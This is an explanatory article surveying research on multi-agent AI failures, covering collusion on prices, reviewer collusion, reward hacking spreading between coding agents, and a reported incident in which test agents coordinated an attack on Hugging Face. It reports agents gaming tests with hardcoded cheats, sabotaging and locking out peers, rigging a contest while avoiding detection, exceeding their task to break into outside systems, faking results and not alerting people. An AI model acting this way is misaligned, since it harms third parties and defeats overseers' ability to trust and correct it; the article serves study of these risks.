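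This is a conflict as Hammond and colleagues use the term, because an agreement to take turns would have left every agent better off. They report similar behaviour in GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which models share fish stocks, pasture or the right to pollute. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but says that whether this works depends on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate.

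### Facts that only one agent knows

A group can also fail when its members do talk. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of candidate A, and each also knows one fact in favour of candidate B that nobody else knows. Each agent alone has more reasons to pick A, but together they have four reasons to pick B and three to pick A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups of people often get it wrong because they spend the discussion on what everyone already knows.

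Anthropic ran 400 such tests for each model. In each test, four agents discussed which job candidate, investment or property to choose, then voted. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running on Claude Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups running on the other models. The weaker groups did worse than a coin toss because the tests were designed so that the shared facts favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents in the weaker groups could reason well enough to get the answer, but they either didn't bring up the decisive facts or didn't give them enough weight when another agent did.

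Another experiment shows how more trust between agents can be dangerous. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted informants. One informant lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any of them might lie. Their reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by comparing the reports. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy on routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

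Anthropic notes that making agents more suspicious would help them with the liar but hurt them in the group discussions, where the agent with the unusual fact is telling the truth. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so models can apparently learn to judge when to trust one another. This fits what Hammond and colleagues expect, which is that miscoordination will lessen as models improve. But Mythos 5 groups still got about 15% of the decisions in the group discussions wrong, while a single agent with the same facts made almost no mistakes.

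### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In its main experiment on conflict, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a machine that ran the server side of a web application, written in Python. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the server code in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, with each run lasting four hours, and says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the design.

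In every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly concluded that the others were overwriting their work to obstruct them, and they responded with sabotage. A human employee in the same position would probably ask the boss which language the company wanted. The agents shut down each other's programs, disguised their own, and in some cases wrote malware that copied itself. Some also locked the others out of the machine. When one copy of Mythos Preview considered this, it noted that it was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

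Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Runs of the fourth kind never settled.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens of runs unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
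| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, mostly within two hours |

In many of the truces, agents apologised in notes to each other, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

The 98% figure is encouraging, but it covers only how the runs ended. In some runs, a copy of Mythos 5 won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Mythos Preview sometimes did the same. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can use force more quickly. In ordinary use, an hour's lockout could do a lot of damage even if it was later reversed.

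A truce isn't always what the users want, either. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the languages and let the winner take over the program. The Rust agent tilted the contest in its own favour by looking for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust was likely to win, and it reminded itself not to be caught doing so. It won, and the other two abandoned their assignments. The contest stopped the fighting, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to the people who had given them their orders.

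Each agent was trying to follow its instructions exactly. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning every agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict if the users want different things. But ordinary precautions would have limited the damage here. The agents had enough control over the machine to lock each other out, and a company could withhold that power from an agent whose job is to rewrite a program. It could also tell agents to stop and ask when they find someone else's recent work in their way. Anthropic wants models to have the judgement to stop and defer to a person when a situation is ambiguous, but it also wants them to work unsupervised. It treats the balance between the two as an open question.

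### Collusion on prices

Sellers are supposed to compete, so agents that cooperate too well in a market can harm customers. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where each bought the same product at the same wholesale price, set its own selling price and tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, each seller has a reason to undercut the others slightly until the price falls close to cost.

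When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public price list. Economists call the first kind of collusion explicit and the second tacit, and cutting off private messages prevents only the explicit kind.

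Identical prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum, since sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under full competition. A better test is whether the price is higher than it would be under competition. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from another company.

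Their starting point is a simple theory of why collusion lasts. Suppose two sellers earn C each per round by keeping prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns a larger amount D for one round, but then the other seller competes for good and both earn a smaller amount N. Let δ be the value a seller puts on a dollar of next round's profit compared with a dollar now. Keeping prices high pays if

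δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

With C at 50, D at 80 and N at 20, the threshold for δ is 0.5. A seller with a δ of 0.3 values endless collusion at about 71 and undercutting at about 89, so it undercuts. A more patient partner then has no reason to keep its own prices high. In the theory, collusion also depends on each seller noticing when the other undercuts, which is harder for a seller with less information about the market.

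| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results mostly fit the theory. Collusion was strongest between agents with the same patience and the same data, and it nearly disappeared with five sellers. Three sellers raised prices even more than two, though they took longer to do so. A difference in model size didn't help customers, because the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed.

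Anthropic saw collusion in groups of up to eight, which seems to conflict with what Keppo and colleagues found for five sellers. The private channel probably explains some of the difference, since their agents couldn't negotiate. Without a channel, Anthropic's agents may have matched prices without raising them much.

There is also some evidence from real markets. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in areas with two competing stations. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's agents, so collusion doesn't seem to require anything like a language model.

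### Collusion that outlasts its reward

AI reviewers can collude too, by approving each other's work when they shouldn't. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's analysis of short programs. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete record of it, but the record was too long for the messages the agents could send, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. But the reward usually favoured approval, and over repeated rounds many pairs began to approve each other's work based on summaries.

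That was arguably a sensible response to an impossible rule, and Cahyono largely agrees. More worryingly, when he told pairs that had begun to collude that the reward had stopped, they kept approving each other's work in 56% of rounds with one of OpenAI's models, 97% with one of Google's and 100% with one of DeepSeek's. Pairs that had never received the reward never colluded.

Replacing one of the agents didn't solve the problem either. Once the reward stopped, the newcomer followed the rule, so the pair no longer colluded, but the old agent kept approving work it hadn't properly checked. If the reward continued, collusion usually came back within five rounds, even when the newcomer ran on another company's model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion every time, but erasing only part of their memories usually didn't.

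The best remedy was to fix the cause by letting the agents send complete records. They then read the records and approved the faulty work Cahyono had planted in only 2 of 135 cases. This is a small study of one game by a single author. He also followed only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds, so the figures may overstate how persistent collusion is. Still, a company that catches two AI reviewers approving each other's work without checking it probably needs to clear their stored history and look for a rule they can't follow, as well as change the incentive.

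Collusion of this kind would also undermine debate between AIs, which works only if each debater tries to expose the other's errors.

### How alike will agents be in ordinary use?

Anthropic used only its own models, and usually gave every agent in a group the same model and nearly the same instructions. It expects agents in ordinary use to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. The 18 identical branch names are therefore close to a worst case.

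Models from different companies can behave differently. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which groups of agents played a cooperation game over several generations, with each generation inheriting successful strategies from the last. Claude agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. Results from Claude alone may therefore be a poor guide to how mixed groups behave.

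But giving agents different instructions won't remove all the similarity between them. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. Two firms' pricing agents that share a model may approach price wars in similar ways, even if their instructions differ.

Making agents more diverse can make it harder for them to fix prices, but it can also make useful coordination harder. In another of Hammond and colleagues' experiments, one model had learned American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another had learned Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. A shared forum makes coordination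 easier, which could stop agents from flooding a queue but also gives sellers somewhere to agree on prices.

Training can involve a similar trade-off. Anderson reports that Anthropic trained Claude to run a business and to resist exploitation by other agents. In a test where agents compete to make money, Claude then lied, threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed cartels. When Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

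## Cheating that spreads from agent to agent: a study of 20,111 agents

Agents can pick up bad habits through training, but they can also copy what they see a teammate do, without any change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how reward hacking spreads this way.

The paper is a single-author preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and Vaid owns part of a start-up that simulates companies with many agents. But Vaid fixed each experiment's design, sample size and predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. Vaid counts an agent once for every round it works, so there are fewer than 20,111 separate agents. About 80% of the 20,111 ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

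### A test that honest code can't pass

Each agent received a programming problem with a file of tests, one of which had the wrong answer. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, for example, the faulty test might give 9 as the largest of 3, 8 and 5. Correct code returns 8 and fails the test. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 9 whenever the list is 3, 8, 5. The instructions prohibited this, as well as changing or bypassing the tests. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to write ABORT and explain why. An honest agent could therefore either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

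Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Correct code always failed one test, so an honest agent had almost no chance of being accepted. Cheating is less tempting in most real projects, because honest work usually passes.

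### Where the first cheats came from

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16. In the first round, 33% of them (133 of 408) cheated, when the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy.

The team instructions included a sentence, which the lone agents hadn't seen, saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave lone agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. So the first cheats came mostly from telling agents how the check worked, rather than from putting them in a team.

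In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because Vaid didn't choose which agents saw one. If a problem is easy to cheat on, agents are more likely to cheat on it in both the first and second rounds, whatever the record contains.

Another experiment avoided this difficulty by using planted records. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 44% cheated when the record contained no cheats, compared with 96% when it contained one accepted cheat. Two other OpenAI models reacted in the same way. With an accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate was 86% instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's was 58% instead of 17%.

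Combining ten comparisons, Vaid reports an odds ratio of 119 for seeing an accepted cheat. This doesn't mean that agents became 119 times as likely to cheat. Odds are the chance of cheating divided by the chance of not cheating, so a rise from 7% to 90% would give

(0.90 / 0.10) / (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 120

although cheating would be only about 13 times as common.

### Permission or demonstration?

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that the system tolerates cheating, or by showing it code that works. Agents often mentioned in their written reasoning that the cheat had been accepted, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its choice. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed only what the agent was told or shown.

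| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat and no acceptance sentence | 6% |
| The acceptance sentence only | 44% |
| A cheat with no label and no acceptance sentence | 64% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, without the sentence | 81% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the sentence | 88% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, with the sentence | 96% |

All these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, but the rows come from three experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. Permission and demonstration each seem enough to produce a lot of cheating. The label experiments show that acceptance matters, and Vaid thinks they favour permission as the explanation. But an unlabelled cheat had at least as much effect as the acceptance sentence.

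Withdrawing approval of a cheat still leaves agents with an example to copy. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%, close to the rate for an unlabelled cheat. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record had labelled as rejected from the start. An agent could run the visible tests itself and see that the trick worked.

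Vaid also measured the internal activity that accompanies explicit permission to cheat in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw an unlabelled cheat scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the model treats the label itself as permission.

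How a cheat is written also affects whether agents copy it. In one experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters.

### What an AI reviewer can and can't stop

A natural remedy is to have an AI read the code instead of relying on faulty tests. Vaid tried this with a reviewer that also ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Unlike the judge that MiniMax's model learned to please during training, this reviewer was rarely fooled, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat (34%) also cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone.

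The reviewer controlled which code the team accepted, but not what the other agents read. Removing rejected cheats from the record might therefore help more than a better reviewer would, though Vaid hasn't tested this.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to cheat on coding tests, then had them work with models that hadn't had this training. Separate AI reviewers blocked most of the cheats, but most reviewers approved more of them when they could see that the code had passed the tests. A faulty test can therefore mislead the reviewer as well as the other agents. Even the reviewers that let almost no cheats through rejected some genuine solutions.

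A cheating agent can also gain influence over a team without other agents copying it. Hu and colleagues had a lead agent assign each task to one of four coders, based partly on how often each coder's code had passed. Several of the models they tried as lead agent chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same coder.

### Warnings before and after acceptance

Honest agents could reduce cheating if they spoke up early enough. When the cheat was unlabelled, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the record already listed it as accepted.

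In teams with one cheater and no labels, warnings reduced the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Where the warning appeared also mattered. A warning that an honest agent left above its own code in an accepted record made almost no difference, as 78 of 84 agents cheated with it and 81 without it.

Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. Hidden tests would catch code written for one visible test, provided that the hidden tests are correct. Telling agents about a known fault is easier but less reliable. With a note that the test was wrong, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

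### Does the habit last?

Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record to see whether they would cheat again. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. The habit seems to have been mostly in the text of the conversation. Similarly, erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in Cahyono's experiments.

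Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over the next three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings, it ended at 12%.

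The planted cheater can't have started all of the cheating. It had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents that weren't planted, yet 11% of the 191 cheated in the first round, so most of those that cheated must have done so without seeing its code. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Seeing honest agents fail can apparently push others towards cheating before there is any cheat to copy.

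On the second problem, all 3,055 agents, a third of those in the network experiment, followed the rule even though each network had a planted cheater. Cheating therefore spread through networks on only one programming problem. We don't know why the two problems produced different results.

### Which models copy?

Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions in which it saw one. With a sample of that size, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 4%. Letting agents read each other's work therefore doesn't inevitably lead to copying.

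Hu and colleagues found a different ranking. They showed each model ten pieces of code that a cheating teammate had written for other tasks, and then gave it a new task. The cheat was a settings file that made failed tests appear to pass.

| Model | Share of submissions that copied the cheat |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
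| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

The studies don't directly contradict each other, because their tests of copying had no models in common. The cheats also differed, and Hu and colleagues' problems had honest solutions that could pass. Still, the studies together are a good reason not to conclude that one company's models resist copying and another's don't.

A model may also have a low cheating rate because it is unable to use the cheat rather than unwilling. Llama 3.3 70B never copied the settings file from a teammate's code, but when a cheating agent wrote a plan for it to follow, it cheated on 16% of problems with a single attempt. GPT-5.5, a more capable model, also rarely copied at first. But when it failed a task and could try again after seeing the error messages, it cheated in about 25% of those cases, which a test of first attempts alone would have missed.

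Hu and colleagues also work out when a rare cheat will spread. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing code that agents share contains a cheat, and each agent reads k pieces of it. The chance that an agent sees a cheat is about k times x. If it then copies the cheat with probability θ (theta), and agents who see no cheat produce honest passing code with probability u, the fraction of cheats in the next round is about x times

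R = kθ / u

The cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five pieces of code and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.625 on easy tasks, which agents solve honestly 80% of the time, and 2 on hard tasks, which they solve honestly 25% of the time. R is higher on the hard tasks because there is less honest code to dilute the cheats, not because the agents are more willing to cheat. In Vaid's experiments almost no honest code passed, which is about as favourable to cheating as a task can be.

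In some of Hu and colleagues' tests, cheating kept growing after the original cheater had left. When Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed code to one another on hard tasks, the comments justifying the cheat became more common and more persuasive.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments started with a planted cheat. Some evidence suggests that agents can also make other agents less likely to follow different rules. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes a trial by AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service and keep an access key secret. Other agents on a forum offered the solution in exchange for the key. The coding agents gave it away in 15% of 181 runs, compared with 2% on ordinary forums.

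### Is it just conformity?

Vaid compares this copying to the way people follow what others in a group do. Language models do follow majorities. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one agent from a group of 50, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked it to choose between two positions. For most of the nine models and 100 pairs of positions they tried, the chance of choosing position A closely followed

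P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(m + h)))

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (all for B) to 1 (all for A), h is the model's own leaning towards A, and β (beta) is how strongly it follows the others.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, the next agent chooses A 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards A. But if 45 of the 50 agents start with B, the next agent chooses A only 6% of the time. That is less than the 10% who already hold A, so the group stays with B even though its members lean slightly towards A. If h is 0.4 instead, the next agent chooses A 17% of the time, and support for A grows until the group switches.

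For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck. De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their minds, and some groups kept the new opinion after those agents were removed. They warn that a small number of such agents can cause such a lasting change, but their main example used 35 of them against 50 ordinary agents.

The size of a group can also change what it chooses. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of agents that earned points for picking the same word. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable, though the size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Both studies use "misalignment" to mean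 a difference between what agents choose individually and what they choose as a group, which need not be harmful.

Group pressure can also make agents less accurate. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko (2026) found that an agent deciding for a group made more mistakes as more of its peers argued for a wrong answer.

But following the majority doesn't explain Vaid's results very well. In the teams with one cheater, the record showed the work of six teammates, five of them honest, and no labels. An agent that followed the majority would have been honest, yet 61 of 80 cheated. They seem to have copied the one teammate whose code passed the test.

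## A group that organised itself, and the AIs used to investigate it: the Hugging Face incident

In most of Vaid's experiments, the researcher planted the first cheat. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing began to cheat together without such prompting and ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

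### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. To measure what the models could do, it ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone.

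Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as one that a model had solved.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was hopeless noticed traces of other agents in a software service they all shared. It left a request for help where they could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages on this improvised message board. By 13 July, according to METR, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

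The attack started on 11 July. Hugging Face shut out the last agents two days later, but most had already stopped. A large batch of runs ended together early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. All 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by then.

### How roles and rules formed

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger token budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this organiser. The group had therefore produced a lead agent by itself, though that agent did not control most of the work. Other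 agents took over the coordination once the attack began.

Agents shared credentials, working code, notes and warnings. They also invented ways to keep order. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long. This time the practice spread. Agents also marked shared files as having one owner. When one such file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate with a spare copy announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing it.

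On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically so that readers could verify the sender. Nineteen agents posted the keys needed for verification, but at least one reader seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

These rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. The agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm", though the word suggests more unity than the group had. Some critics also find it needlessly frightening, according to Understanding AI.

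### Answers or information about the scorer?

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They hoped records on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer.

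METR had AI assistants label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| What the agent was after | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Whatever it might find | 44 |
| Completing another agent's assignment | 25 |
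| Resetting the software it had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When asked for each agent's main motive, the assistants named the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR didn't check these labels in detail. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, although it agrees that most agents already had the correct flag. METR's explanation seems better for agents that were sure their task was impossible, because those agents had no reason to expect a genuine solution.

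The transcript check that worried the agents didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so they could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks. The founder passed its mistaken belief in the check to its successor, and others repeated it on the board. Understanding AI warns that agent groups may be prone to groupthink, and this looks like an example, though an agent working alone could have made the same mistake.

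### Which agents objected

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them still joined in, some perhaps only briefly. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused to take part, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. The second agent was probably taking part in the attack itself and objecting only to this tactic.

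Other agents could also change an objecting agent's mind. One agent stopped because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, though no agent had the authority to give it. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate on some tasks, which may be why they treated messages from unfamiliar agents as instructions.

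No agent in METR's transcripts alerted a person, and METR's search found only between three and six that considered it. Some decided it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and some raised the problem on the message board instead. The model that Zarov and colleagues trained to work as an organisation also became less likely to report trouble to people outside the group.

### What needed a group

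Agents were already looking for ways around the test when they found the board, so the cheating didn't depend on a group. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, a lone agent in training had tried to get past its internet restrictions because it couldn't open the files for a spreadsheet task. Individual agents also made the main discoveries in the attack on Hugging Face, so one capable agent with enough time might have broken in on its own.

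But a lone agent could not have studied the scorer as this group did, because an agent shuts down when it submits its answer and never sees what the scorer does next. Some agents left behind small programs to report this to the board, where agents still running could read it.

Other agents risked their own tasks by taking part in experiments that could disable them. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and pressed them to go through with the experiments. One recruiter told a hesitant agent that its own chances were already gone and that the result "saves hundreds". An agent working alone would have no use for a result it could get only by ending its own run.

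The board also let work continue after the agent that began it had stopped, and let discoveries spread quickly. After one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

METR thinks that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones, even if it ran for a very long time. That is plausible, but METR ran no comparison, and its transcripts cover only agents that had found the board. The best comparison would be with the tens of thousands of agents that hadn't found it. METR also can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the group still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

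### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at an average of one million tokens, three people working full-time would need more than ten years to read them, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost.

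The AI assistants made some ordinary mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. An early search for deception missed that agents had faked some of the results in their own transcripts. Later searches found such faking in at least 96 transcripts, though only as small and obvious tests.

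More worryingly, the assistants tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description. The assistant's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second assistant review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it. Both assistants ran on the same model, so the second made the same mistake as the first.

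GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and 122 of the transcripts came from its own agents. METR noticed no lies in the assistants' analysis, but it couldn't rule them out. It was concerned that reading so many examples of agents colluding might have made the assistants more likely to collude themselves.

### How the investigators checked the work

The most useful checks compared the assistants' work with separate records. On their second visit, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three of those agents in the transcripts they had then, and OpenAI later found six. This showed that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set. When the assistants traced 100 random messages through the new set, they identified a likely author for 99. METR concludes that the agents in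 this set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is a little overconfident, since one miss in 100 is also consistent with about 95%. The transcripts record only a bit over 90% of that activity, because some end early and others lost stretches when an agent's container reset.

Most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so the assistants estimated when they happened from nearby actions with recorded times. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them from the rest, and the median error was 12 seconds. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. Estimates could still be off by hours in transcripts with few known times.

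These tests help establish who wrote what, and when, but they can't show why an agent acted as it did. To judge that, the investigators read excerpts, most of which the assistants had chosen. METR's evidence is therefore stronger on what agents did than on what they didn't do. A person can read an excerpt and confirm that one agent pressed another to sacrifice its run, but the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends on the assistants not having missed other cases.

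### How reliably can an AI audit another?

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested five models as auditors on transcripts in which human reviewers had already labelled misbehaviour. When set to raise a false alarm on 5% of transcripts without misbehaviour, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models told to underperform, so they may not represent models that do so unprompted.

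A 5% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor flags 80 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct. Even after people have checked all 575, they have still missed 20 cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where someone has to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The estimate is

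true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

which gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%, in this example. But if the false-alarm rate on the new transcripts is really 4%, the same flags imply 2.3%. The method is therefore safer for common behaviour, such as joining the attack, than for rare behaviour.

Hall and Thompson think models will inevitably have to oversee other models, because agents produce so much text. METR's experience supports this, since the investigators say they could not have done similar work in the time without AI. It also supports the worry that an overseer of the same kind as the agents it watches may share their faults or even side with them. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models go easier on others from the same company.

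Using an auditor from another company should reduce the risk, but developers may not want a competitor to process their records. Hugging Face's investigation suggests a way to avoid sharing them. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company ran GLM 5.2, a freely available Chinese model, on its own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events, so the logs, which contained stolen credentials, never left its systems.

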